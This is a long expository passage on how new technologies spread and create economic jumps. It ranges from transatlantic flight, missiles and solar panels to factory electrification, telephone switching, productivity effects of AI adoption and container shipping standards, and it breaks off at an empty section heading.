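An aircraft needs enough range to cross an ocean before its other qualities matter for the crossing. Record speeds for ships crossing the Atlantic had risen slowly for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber in June 1919, taking around 16 hours. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have flown 1,600 miles instead of a few hundred feet, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a discontinuity.

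The size of the jump in 1919 therefore depended on how many years aeroplanes had been getting faster before they had the range to cross the Atlantic. If aeroplanes were barely faster than ships in 1903 and four times as fast in 1919, the ratio of their speeds grew by about 9 per cent a year, and a crossing by air in 1911 would have been only about twice as fast as a liner.

Without a barrier of this kind, the faster-growing technology would have overtaken the slower one gradually. Grace illustrates this with altitude records. If rockets start out below other craft but improve faster, the overall record starts rising faster when they catch up, but it doesn't jump. A jump happens only if something keeps the new technology from competing until it is already ahead.

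The 1919 flight set a new speed record, but travel changed slowly. Scheduled passenger flights across the Atlantic by aeroplane began only in 1939, and ships carried more passengers than aircraft until the late 1950s. Passenger traffic also depended on reaching thresholds in safety, payload and fares.

Missiles differ from aeroplanes because physics ties their range to their speed. An intercontinental ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees with speed v travels a distance

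R = v² / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is v/√2, which equals √(gR/2). For a distance of 1,600 miles this comes to about 8,000 miles an hour, in line with Grace's estimate of 7,000 knots. A slower missile would fall into the sea. Any ballistic missile able to cross the Atlantic therefore had to break the speed record by a huge margin.

The Soviet R-7 made the first successful test flight of an intercontinental missile in August 1957. Early intercontinental missiles travelled at around 11,000 miles an hour and cut the shortest time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace argues that someone following rocket speeds could have foreseen the jump. Evidence from shorter-range rockets supports this. In 1944 the German V-2 covered about 200 miles in roughly five minutes, already several times faster than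 any bomber. It remained uncertain when rockets would gain intercontinental range and how accurate they would be.

The jump was not inevitable, though. If aeroplanes had improved as quickly as rockets, or if long-range rockets had come much later, bombers might already have been nearly as fast as the first long-range rockets. A forecaster therefore has to follow both the new technology and the one it would replace.

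### Solar panels and the price of electricity

A cost threshold can be difficult to reach because the cost of many manufactured goods falls mainly as firms make more of them, and firms will not make many until someone buys them. Aircraft designers did not face this problem with the Atlantic, since they could extend range without anyone flying across it.

Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, described the regularity in 1936 after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. The experience curve, or Wright's law, is the regularity that unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. As a formula,

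C(x) = C₁ × x^(-b)

where x is the total number of units made so far, C₁ is the cost of the first, and b sets the speed of the decline. Each doubling multiplies cost by 2^(-b). Solar panels have become about 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling, which makes b about 0.32.

Suppose a panel costs $4 a watt and would sell widely at $1. If the cost falls 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, reaching $1 takes 6.2 doublings, which means cumulative output must grow to about 74 times its starting level. If cumulative output doubles every two and a half years, this takes about 15 years. If the cost falls only 10 per cent per doubling, reaching $1 takes 13 doublings and about 9,000 times the starting output. A modest error in the estimated learning rate can therefore make the threshold seem reachable when it is not.

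The first buyers of solar panels came from niche markets, small groups of customers who will buy a technology while it is still too expensive or too weak for general use. Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical silicon cell in 1954, and the American satellite Vanguard 1 carried solar cells into orbit in 1958. The satellite's chemical battery ran down within months, while the cells powered a transmitter for six years. The price per watt hardly mattered for this use. In the 1970s solar panels came into use on offshore platforms, navigation buoys and remote telephone relays, where the alternative was to send someone out with a fresh battery. Pocket calculators followed. Each use had its own threshold price, far above the price of electricity from the grid.

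The niche markets were too small to bring the price all the way down, and government subsidies supported much of the next decline. Japan began large-scale subsidies for household systems in 1994. From 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, several times what households then paid for electricity. Other European countries adopted similar schemes, and Chinese manufacturers built factories to supply them. China's own support for installations grew quickly after 2011.

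In constant dollars, the price of a solar module fell from around $100 a watt in the mid-1970s to about 40 cents in 2019 and roughly 10 cents by 2025. A shortage of refined silicon kept prices almost flat between about 2004 and 2008, even though output was growing fast. Prices then dropped steeply as new silicon plants opened and factories competed for orders. A forecaster who fitted Wright's law to the flat period alone would have wrongly concluded that learning had stopped, because prices can diverge from costs for years.

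The fit also does not prove that production caused the whole decline. When output grows exponentially, so does cumulative production, and a model in which the price falls by a fixed percentage each year fits about as well. Government research, larger factories and techniques borrowed from the computer chip industry also lowered costs. The cause matters for policy because early subsidies bring the threshold closer if experience drives the decline, but a country could wait and buy the panels later if time and outside research drive it. Both explanations are probably partly right, since larger factories and specialised equipment depended on large orders.

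Solar panels became worth buying in sunny places with expensive electricity long before they could compete with coal plants. Because buyers faced different thresholds, installations did not jump at a single price. Annual world installations grew from about 0.3 gigawatts in 2000 to 17 in 2010, 140 in 2020 and 600 in 2024, an average increase of more than a third per year. Official forecasts were repeatedly too low. The growth was closer to a long exponential climb than to the sudden reversal in chess.

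The sharpest recent jump in solar installations came in May 2025, when Chinese developers hurried to finish projects before the country ended guaranteed prices for new ones on 1 June. They connected about 93 gigawatts that month and only about 14 in June. China added roughly 315 gigawatts over the whole year, about half the world total, which was only modestly higher than in 2024. At the start of 2026, forecasters expected world installations that year to be flat or slightly lower, with a marked fall in China. Cheap panels alone no longer ensure growth. Where solar power is already plentiful, it lowers the price of electricity at midday, when panels produce the most, so even as panels get cheaper, the electricity they sell earns less.

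### Moving a technology into a new market

Solar cells were used in space decades before they became common on rooftops because the two markets had different requirements. In *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, Levinthal (1998) built a general explanation around this kind of move between markets. He borrowed the idea of punctuated equilibrium from evolutionary biology, in which species stay much the same for long periods and new ones appear in comparatively short bursts. He argued that the critical event is usually the application of existing technology to a new domain, which he calls speciation, rather than a transformation of the technology itself.

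Users in the new domain judge the technology by different criteria, so engineers begin to improve qualities that hardly mattered before. More money may also be available there, which speeds up the work. The technology can then become good enough to enter other markets and displace older technologies. Its arrival looks sudden to observers in those markets, although engineers have been developing it elsewhere for years.

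Levinthal's case is wireless communication. Heinrich Hertz built his apparatus in the late 1880s to test a theory of electromagnetic waves, which only required a detectable spark across a room. In the 1890s, Guglielmo Marconi and others adapted similar equipment for telegraphy, where distance mattered. Wireless was worse than a cable in most respects, but no cable could reach a ship at sea, so shipping companies and navies were willing to pay for a service that was slow and easily disrupted.

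Sending speech by radio required a steady wave instead of bursts of sparks, and engineers developed better transmitters and receivers for this purpose in the early twentieth century. The requirements changed again when broadcasting began to spread in 1920, because broadcasters needed anyone with a receiver to be able to listen. Such open access had been a defect for private telegrams.

Mobile telephony took longer. An American car telephone service opened in 1946, the earliest start date that Bento and Wilson considered for mobile phones, but each city had only a few channels, so very few people could call at once. The next year, engineers at Bell Laboratories proposed dividing a city into small cells and reusing the same frequencies in cells that were far enough apart. The network would have to track each caller and pass the call from one cell to the next, which was impractical without cheap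 electronic switching. The first commercial cellular network opened in Tokyo in 1979.

This history supports Levinthal on ships and broadcasting, where existing equipment served users with different needs. It supports him less on speech and cellular telephony, which depended on new components as well as new markets. His theory is also better at explaining a successful move to a new market than at predicting one, because the market that matters is often obvious only afterwards. Still, it corrects the simplest threshold forecasts, which assume that the required level of performance stays fixed while the technology improves. Marconi did not have to match the telegraph cable, because he found customers whom it could not serve and whose requirements he could meet.

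## Rebuilding factories and firms around a new technology

American manufacturers began driving machinery with electric motors in 1883, but the large rise in manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s. Most factories were laid out for steam or water power, and owners had to change their buildings, machines and routines before a motor was worth much more than the engine it replaced. The limitations of the motors themselves explain little of the delay, since motors worked well enough for many factories by the early 1890s.

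The economist Paul David made the history of electrification famous at a time when computers seemed to have done little for measured productivity. His paper *Computer and Dynamo* compared computers with the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work, notes that only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light at the turn of the twentieth century, two decades after the invention of the light bulb. Steam power had also been slow to raise economic growth. Some economists now cite electrification when they argue that AI will spread slowly.

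### From line shafts to separate motors

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the change from engineers' reports of the time. In a typical steam factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from these line shafts, usually through shorter shafts, to parallel rows of machines. Other belts ran between floors through holes that could also let a fire spread. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and friction consumed between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

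The earliest electric factories kept nearly all of this. Owners replaced the steam engine or water wheel with a motor that turned the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill got cheap power from a dam upriver, but the work on the factory floor hardly changed.

In the 1890s some firms adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. Managers could shut down one department while the others ran, and builders could add wings at right angles to the main building, where a long shaft would have been awkward to connect. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of production, so even the largest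 saving would have lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent.

The larger benefits came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, so materials travelled shorter distances. Clearing the belts from the ceiling made room for travelling cranes and let in more light. The US Government Printing Office fitted another forty presses into the same floor area. F. B. Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, told a technical meeting in 1901 that factories often produced 20 or 30 per cent more with the same workers and machines. Crocker was summarising manufacturers' own reports, and speakers at such meetings were probably enthusiasts, so his figures are better read as the gains from a good conversion than from an average one.

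Unit drive had disadvantages that group drive avoided. Machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so a shared motor can be fairly small, but a separate motor must meet its own machine's peak demand. The motors for unit drive often had five to seven times the combined capacity of those for group drive. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, which they had always built to take power from a belt. In 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted 30 per cent of their range. Cheap alternating-current motors ran at a nearly fixed speed, so they were unsuitable for many jobs until factories adopted more specialised tools. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine ran its line shafts from an electric motor until 1962.

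Nobody counted how many factories used each system. Devine infers from engineering debates, machine tool design and the growth of electric utilities that unit drive became the most common form of electric drive only after the First World War, more than thirty years after factories first used motors.

### The electric share of factory power

Historians quote different figures for the electric share of factory power in 1900, some under 5 per cent and others about 10. The census for 1899 supports the lower figure. The best data are in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* and Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*, a table in *Historical Statistics of the United States*. The shares below are electric motor horsepower divided by each source's total.

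| Year | Devine | Atack and Bateman |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 4.8% | 4.5% or 4.8% |
| 1904 | | 11.6% |
| 1909 | 24.7% | 25.4% |
| 1919 | 53.1% | 55.0% |
| 1929 | 78.4% | 82.3% |

The two sources use almost the same figures for motors but different totals. They differ in how they count factories that burned coal to generate their own electricity, as many did. Devine counts power where it reaches the machines, including every motor but leaving out engines that only turned a generator. Atack and Bateman's total includes those engines but not the motors they powered. The choice of total makes little difference to the share in 1899 but adds four percentage points in 1929. The two shares for 1899 in the right-hand column come from two versions of that year's census total.

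The abstract of *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) gives the share in 1900 as 10 per cent, but the main text gives "less than ten percent" and cites Devine's data. The 10 per cent figure is therefore a loose upper limit, not a competing measurement. If the share grew at an even rate between the censuses for 1899 and 1904, it was about 6 per cent in 1900 and reached 10 per cent around 1903. Reasonable round figures for 1920 and 1930 are 55 and 80 per cent.

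All these shares measure the capacity of the equipment, not the work it did. Because unit drive needed much more motor capacity for the same work, its spread in the 1920s raised the national electric share even when it was installed in factories that already ran entirely on electricity. The 1929 figure therefore probably overstates the share of work done by motors.

Comparing these shares with Devine's productivity series shows that adoption and productivity did not rise together.

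| Period | Rise in electric share (percentage points) | Change in output per hour worked | Change in output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 20 | +14% | −15% |
| 1909–1919 | 28 | +12% | −18% |
| 1919–1929 | 25 | +72% | +52% |

Motors spread slightly more in the 1910s than in the 1920s, but output per hour rose six times as much in the later decade. This is consistent with productivity gains depending on how factories used their motors, but doesn't prove it, because much else changed after the First World War.

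David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, examined the break more closely using total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades and then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a few booming industries such as car-making cannot explain the change. David and Wright credit both electrification and a change in the labour market. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer. Ford's assembly methods were spreading in the same years.

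### Why owners kept their old factories

An owner with a working steam factory had already paid for it and could recover little by scrapping it. It therefore made sense to compare the running cost of the old factory with the full cost of a new one, including construction. Suppose an old mill makes cloth for 90 cents a yard. A better-designed electric mill would make it for 75 cents, but the owner would also need 20 cents a yard to recover the cost of building. Replacing the old mill would lose money, because cloth from the new one would cost 95 cents a yard in total.

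If a new steam mill also cost 20 cents a yard to build, its cloth would cost 110 cents a yard in total, so a newcomer with no mill would choose electricity. New firms and growing industries therefore tend to adopt first, while established firms wait until their equipment wears out or its running costs rise.

Higher wages can bring that moment forward. If all the running costs in the example are wages, and wages rise by half while the cost of building stays the same, the old mill's cloth costs 135 cents and the new mill's 132.5. Scrapping the old mill now pays, although the technology is no better. This may be one way the labour market of the 1920s sped up electrification.

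David and Wright argue that factories were slow to adopt electric power before the 1920s mainly because replacing serviceable plant was unprofitable. They also point to power supply. In 1909 factories generated their own current for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought the current for 57 per cent of it from utilities. Larger steam turbines and longer transmission lines had substantially lowered the real price of utility electricity from about 1914, and a small firm could now use motors without building a power station.

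Damron tested these explanations with yearly reports on 714 cotton mills in North Carolina. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926. Mills with water power, which cost little to run once installed, were slower to convert than mills with steam. After 1915 nearly all new mills started with electricity. Of the 136 that opened after 1919, only 19 started without it. Three of those 19 had moved into an existing factory, and five others were in towns where no other mill was electrified.

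In 1929 purchased electricity supplied 77 per cent of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills but only 41 per cent in Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

### Rapid gains where power was cheap

In *Powering Up Productivity* (2020, revised 2024), Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues dispute the standard account's implication that a factory had to wait a long time for its own gains from electricity. They studied manufacturing in large urban US counties from 1890 to 1940, using the fact that early electricity was cheapest near hydroelectric plants and most useful to industries that needed a lot of power.

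Fiszbein and colleagues measured the productivity gap between power-intensive industries and others within each county, then tested whether it had widened more in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant. Simply comparing places near and far from hydropower would be misleading, since a river might help a county's industry in other ways. Their method removes the effect of anything that helped all of a county's industries equally, or helped one industry equally everywhere.

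By 1900, proximity to hydropower had raised output per worker by about 4 per cent in an industry with high power needs relative to one with low needs. The gain reached about 11 per cent by 1920 and then held steady. A national comparison of industries that ignored location showed gains only in 1930. The researchers conclude that expensive or unavailable electricity was the main barrier, and that firms could reorganise quickly once they had cheap power. Capital per worker and the mix of occupations also began to change within about a decade of electricity's arrival.

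The evidence for gains as early as 1900 is weaker than the evidence for gains by 1920, because it relies on a map of the hydroelectric plants operating in 1912. When the researchers instead used a list of plants from 1900, the results were much noisier and showed gains only by 1920. The data come at ten-year intervals, so "immediate" means within about a decade, and the study could not detect a loss that lasted two or three years.

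Among Damron's mills, output per worker rose by about 10 per cent after a mill adopted electricity, and total factor productivity by about 9 per cent, relative to mills that did not adopt it. Damron compared each mill with its own earlier record, which removes the effect of lasting differences between mills, such as location. More productive mills were no more likely to electrify first, so it is less likely that good management explains both the adoption and the gains. But these figures are averages over all the years after conversion, so they too could hide a short early loss.

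Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 10 per cent more per worker than mills with no electricity. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water power produced about 1 per cent more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the view that owners had to rebuild around the motor to benefit much. But the comparison is between different mills, and the fully electric ones may have had other advantages, such as newer buildings.

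Damron could not observe how the mills arranged their machines, so the case that reorganisation explains the gain rests partly on ruling out other explanations. Electrified mills had more horsepower and more spindles per worker, but these differences explained little of the gain, and Damron found no clear increase in night shifts or product quality.

### How local gains and slow national growth fit together

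A new technology can quickly raise productivity in the factories that use it while national productivity grows slowly, if few factories have it. Electric motors accounted for less than 5 per cent of factory power in 1899. If the factories using them produced a matching share of output and had all become 10 per cent more productive since 1883, national manufacturing productivity would have risen by only about half a per cent over those sixteen years, too little to detect in the statistics of the time.

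The same arithmetic fits the 1920s less well. If each switch to electric power raised productivity by 10 per cent, the rise in the electric share from 53 to 78 per cent would have added about 2.5 per cent to national productivity over the decade. Total factor productivity in manufacturing rose by 76 per cent. Damron cites earlier studies that credit electrification with a quarter to a half of this growth, which would be a gain of roughly 15 to 33 per cent.

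The way adoption is measured may explain part of the gap. Damron's records show whether a mill used electricity but not how. A mill that put a motor on its line shafts in 1912 and a motor on every machine in 1924 counts as electrified from 1912 onward, so the estimate misses much of what the later change added. Cotton mills may also have gained less than other factories. Damron linked the records of 1,140 plants in other industries between 1915 and 1920, and in these plants electrification was associated with about 25 per cent more output per worker, although that estimate is less precise. The studies that attribute up to half of the growth to electrification may also be including some effects of higher wages and better management.

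Fiszbein and colleagues are probably right that the gains from electrification began early where electricity was cheap, and that poor supply delayed them elsewhere. But their results do not show that reorganising factories was easy. Damron found that older mills converted more slowly than new ones even as the grid spread, which the price of electricity alone does not easily explain.

### Telephone switching at AT&T

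Telephone switching is a useful comparison because one company, AT&T, controlled most of the American network and could plan the whole change itself. Almon Strowger applied for a patent on an automatic telephone switch in 1889, and a small independent company opened an exchange using it in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. AT&T kept its human operators until 1919, when it began installing automatic exchanges, and it converted its last manual exchange only in 1978.

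In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) asked why automating telephone operators' work took so long when their central task, connecting one line to another, was so narrow. Operators once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce, and the company had arranged most of its business around them. They took numbers by voice, recorded call details for billing and helped customers whose calls failed. With automatic switching, customers needed telephones with dials, and numbers and directories had to suit people dialling for themselves. During the changeover, automatic exchanges also had to work with manual ones in the same city.

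The costs and benefits depended on the size of the local market. In a small town, switching equipment was expensive compared with an operator. In a large city, manual service became harder to run as the network grew, because many calls passed through two exchanges and required an operator at each. The number of possible pairs of exchanges to connect rose from 45 with ten exchanges to 4,950 with a hundred. AT&T therefore automated large cities first and moved to smaller places as equipment became cheaper and demand grew. More than half of the American network had mechanical switching by 1940.

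The thirty-year delay before 1919 and the fifty-nine-year rollout after it had somewhat different causes. AT&T spent much of the earlier period adapting the switch and its own operations to each other. In the later period it had a working system, but many local markets were still too small for automation to be profitable. A forecast based only on the cost of switches would have predicted the change too early, and a forecast of rapid completion based on the first conversions would have been wrong by decades.

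AT&T is a single case and was a dominant firm, so its experience cannot show how long automation usually takes. Stronger competition might have forced it to automate sooner, but a fragmented industry would have found it harder to coordinate new numbers and equipment across a city.

### The productivity J-curve

Firms spend working time reorganising around a new technology, and national accounts record little of what that time produces. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) used this under-recording to explain why measured productivity might fall as a major technology spreads. The productivity J-curve is this fall during reorganisation, followed by a rise.

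The accounts treat a new machine as investment, which counts as output. When employees spend a year redesigning a production line or learning new methods, they also create something of lasting value, but statisticians usually record only their wages and the goods they did not make. A simplified version of the argument needs four quantities. Let B be the yearly output that a firm's workers and machines could produce in the old way. Let U be the value of the unmeasured assets they create during the year, and N the stock of such assets already in use. Each dollar of that stock adds r dollars to output every year. The firm's full production is B + rN, but U of this never appears in the accounts, so recorded output is

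Y = B + rN − U

When reorganisation begins, N is zero and U is positive, so recorded output drops below B. Once the new system is in use and spending on it slows, rN exceeds U and recorded output rises above B. If the number of workers stays the same, recorded output per worker follows the same path.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make goods worth $10 million a year. For two years, it assigns ten of them to redesign the plant and train their colleagues. This redesign and training is worth $1 million a year, but the firm cannot use it until it is finished. After that, each dollar of the resulting $2 million asset adds 30 cents a year to output.

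| Year | Workers making goods | Unmeasured assets created | Recorded output | Recorded output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $0 | $10.0 million | $100,000 |
| 2 | 90 | $1 million | $9.0 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | 90 | $1 million | $9.0 million | $90,000 |
| 4 | 100 | $0 | $10.6 million | $106,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10 per cent in the second year and jumps by nearly 18 per cent in the fourth. Both changes are misleading, because the workers produce $10 million of value in each of the first three years and the true gain in the fourth is 6 per cent. That gain is a return on the earlier work. Ignoring interest and wear, the firm recovers its $2 million after three years and four months of higher output.

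A dip alone does not show that a rise will follow. If the redesign had failed, the accounts for the second and third years would look the same. The dip could also last a long time in an economy where firms keep increasing such spending.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock-market values to estimate the size of the hidden assets. If investors value firms at much more than their recorded assets, and the gap is larger for firms with more computers, some of the gap may be unmeasured assets that accompany computers. When they included the hidden assets linked to computer hardware and software, the level of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was about 15.9 per cent higher than in the official figures. The estimate depends on how far share prices reflect such assets, since investors may also pay more for a firm because it has market power or because they are too optimistic.

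Electrification fits the J-curve only loosely. Output per unit of capital in American manufacturing fell by about half between 1879 and 1919 and then recovered sharply, which looks like a J. But the fall began before factories had motors, and much of the capital was ordinary buildings and machines that statisticians did count. Output per hour grew slowly before the 1920s but never fell between consecutive census dates in Devine's series.

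### Industrial AI in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) looked for the dip in individual businesses. They worked with the Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021. Each standard deviation increase in AI use (a measure of the typical spread between businesses) was associated with 1.33 per cent lower productivity in the short run.

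That figure may understate the harm, because firms that adopt a new technology are often better run to begin with. The researchers therefore used instrumental variables, a method that uses an outside influence on adoption that should not affect productivity in any other way. They estimated that adoption lowered productivity by about 44 per cent among marginal adopters, those whose decision depended on the outside influence. The result does not apply to the average user of AI. Few businesses could also bear so large a loss for long, and estimates of this kind can be badly wrong if the outside influence affects productivity by another route.

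Businesses that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others, if they survived. This is the study's best evidence for the rising part of the curve, but the comparison leaves out firms that adopted AI and then closed, so it suffers from selection on the outcome.

The losses were concentrated in older businesses, much as older mills had found electricity harder to adopt. About a third of the loss in those businesses was linked to their abandoning structured management practices, such as tracking production targets. A factory that stops monitoring its production has probably become less efficient, so this part of the loss is probably real. In the J-curve model, by contrast, part of the recorded loss is an illusion because workers are creating valuable assets that the accounts miss.

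Both surveys predate the widespread use of generative AI, which began with ChatGPT in late 2022. The manufacturers in the study were using tools such as machine vision and predictive models, often built into physical production. An office worker can start using a chatbot without moving any machinery, so the dip may differ in size and length for generative AI. But a firm that wants AI to run a whole process still has to redesign that process.

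### The dispute over American productivity figures

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the rising part of the curve had become visible in national data. He estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent a year over the previous decade. The government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output appeared to be growing strongly, which implied that productivity was higher than previously thought.

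The revision to jobs contributed only a small part of the change. It removed 403,000 jobs, about a quarter of a per cent of all American payroll jobs, so it could raise measured productivity by about that much. The rest depended on output, for which Brynjolfsson used a projection that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent in the last quarter. The government's first estimate, published later that month, was 1.4 per cent. This gap lowers output in the quarter by about 0.6 per cent, although part of it came from a federal shutdown, which should have had little effect on private business productivity.

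Sceptics also pointed to what firms reported. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 per cent said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years, though on average the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Executives may not notice small gains, and a few large firms could raise the national figure while most saw no change. Still, the answers are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI was the main cause of faster national productivity growth by 2025.

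Productivity can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI. Employers who find it hard to hire may get more from the staff they have, and output per worker rises automatically when low-productivity businesses shrink. Researchers cannot separate these causes using national totals. A stronger test would be whether productivity rose most in the industries and firms that had reorganised around AI, after allowing for their earlier growth rates. Fiszbein and colleagues could make a similar comparison for electricity because they knew which counties had cheap power and which industries needed it most, although their data were collected only once a decade.

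## Networks and standards that had to exist first

Unlike a factory owner rebuilding around electric motors, a port could not adopt shipping containers on its own. A crane for unloading containers earns nothing until ships bring them, and those ships need similar cranes at the other end of the route. Such networks can take years to get started and then grow quickly, as container shipping and the internet did. In both cases, a shared standard joined systems that had developed separately.

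### Counting routes

With n connected places, each can exchange goods or messages with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every route twice, once from each end, so the number of possible routes is

n(n − 1) / 2

The spread of containers gives real values for n. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) dates the first container port or rail terminal in each of 157 countries. Five countries had one in 1966, which made 10 possible pairs. By 1970 there were 30 countries and 435 pairs, and by 1983 there were 122 countries and 7,381 pairs. The last five of those 122 countries added 595 pairs, about sixty times as many as the first five.

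But counting routes overstates their value. The countries of 1966 were the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands and India, while those of 1983 were Bermuda, Ethiopia, Guinea, Malta and Myanmar. The formula gives a route between Bermuda and Myanmar the same weight as one between the United States and West Germany.

Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet system for linking nearby computers, used a formula for the value of a network around 1980 to persuade customers to install larger ones. *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks* (Metcalfe, 2006) gives the value of a network of N users as A × N² and its cost as C × N, where A is the value per connection and C is the cost of connecting each user. Value overtakes cost at N = C/A, the network's critical mass. If A were $10, the $5,000 that Metcalfe's company charged for its first Ethernet card in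 1980 would imply a critical mass of 500 users, and the 1982 price of $1,000 would imply 100. A network of 200 users would then have been worth less than it cost at the 1980 price, but more than it cost at the 1982 price.

Metcalfe concedes that nobody had tested the formula against real networks. Odlyzko and Tilly (2005), in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, argue that value grows more slowly, like n × log(n). According to GroupLens' *Challenge to Metcalfe's Law*, this is mainly because most possible contacts are worth little to any one user. If the second most valuable contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, each user's total grows roughly like log(n). The online commentary *Metcalfe’s Law* defends the original formula with data on Facebook and Tencent, but both companies' networks succeeded.

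The choice of formula affects how much a shared standard seems to be worth. Five incompatible systems of 20 ports each have 950 routes in total, and a common standard would raise that to 4,950. Total value would rise about fivefold if it were proportional to the number of routes, but by only 54 per cent under Odlyzko and Tilly's rule. That is still a large gain for existing ports if converting them is cheap enough.

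### Rival boxes and a common standard

In the early 1950s dockers still moved most general cargo by hand, one sack or crate at a time, and ships often spent two-thirds of their working time in port. Bernhofen and colleagues cite a 1964 estimate that port costs made up 49 per cent of the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy in France, while the ocean voyage made up 24 per cent. American, British and French railways had tried sealed boxes before the Second World War, but they lacked suitable cranes and the dockers' unions resisted.

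On 26 April 1956 Malcom McLean, who ran an American trucking business, sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston aboard the *Ideal-X*, a wartime tanker with a strengthened deck. The cranes that handled the containers had also been used for other work first. The first crane designed for containers began operating in January 1959 and could move 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times as much as a gang of dockers.

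McLean's company, later called Sea-Land, used 35-foot containers because that was the longest trailer length every American state allowed. Matson, a West Coast shipping line, chose 24 feet. Egyedi reports in *The Standardized Container* that the two firms carried 70 per cent of American container traffic in 1965. Neither needed a common size because each kept its containers within its own network of ships and trucks, but a railway or foreign port that wanted to serve every shipping line did.

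In 1961 an American committee settled on lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, which matched neither firm's boxes. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set up its own committee the same year. Several European delegations wanted a width of 2,500 millimetres, 62 millimetres more than the American 8 feet, but gave way to keep the 40-foot length. The committee also needed a common corner fitting so that any crane could grip any box. Sea-Land held a patent on one design and released the patent in 1963, even though the American committee had rejected Sea-Land's box length. ISO accepted a modified version of the design in 1965.

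Accounts give different dates for the international container standard because it came in parts. The committee agreed the sizes by 1964 and the rules for strength and lifting in 1965, but published the standard for sizes only in February 1968. Vince Grey, the committee's former secretary, recalled in ISO's *Friendship among equals* that the last essential part was agreed at a meeting in Moscow in 1967. Orders then rose rapidly, he said, because buyers no longer feared spending a fortune on the wrong containers. Leasing companies also expanded their fleets, which spared shippers the cost of buying containers.

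Railways, like ports, had to convert to containers. Eleven European railways formed a joint company, Intercontainer, in 1967, and engineers designed a 60-foot wagon that could carry three 20-foot boxes, two 30-foot boxes, or one 20-foot and one 40-foot box. Austria and Switzerland, which have no coast, joined the network by rail in 1968. On British and European docks, the cargo handled per hour of labour rose from 1.7 tons in 1965 to 30 by 1970–71. Containers carried about 20 per cent of Britain's suitable cargo in 1967 and about 80 per cent in 1973. Traffic through Rotterdam grew about 40 per cent a year, from the equivalent of 150,000 twenty-foot boxes in 1968 to 1.1 million in 1974.

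The timing only partly fits Grey's account. In Bernhofen and colleagues' list, no country opened its first container terminal in 1967, and 14 did in 1968. But transatlantic services had begun in 1966, before the Moscow meeting, and many of the terminals that opened in 1968 must have been under construction by then. European shipping lines had another reason to convert, because Sea-Land was charging 12 per cent less than their cartel's rates. Official approval also did not create demand by itself. The committee also drew up smaller sizes to suit European and Soviet railways, but Grey recalled that nobody bought them for the new service.

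The standard probably affected how widely containers spread more than whether they spread at all. McLean had shown that containers worked, and without it a few large firms could have extended their private systems across the main oceans, but those systems seem much less likely to have reached 122 countries.

The agreed sizes were very hard to change later. American delegates asked for larger containers in the 1980s, and the committee eventually drafted a standard for a 49-foot box. It dropped the idea after a worldwide survey found that the new box would require costly changes to ships, cranes and railway wagons for little gain.

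### How much trade containers created

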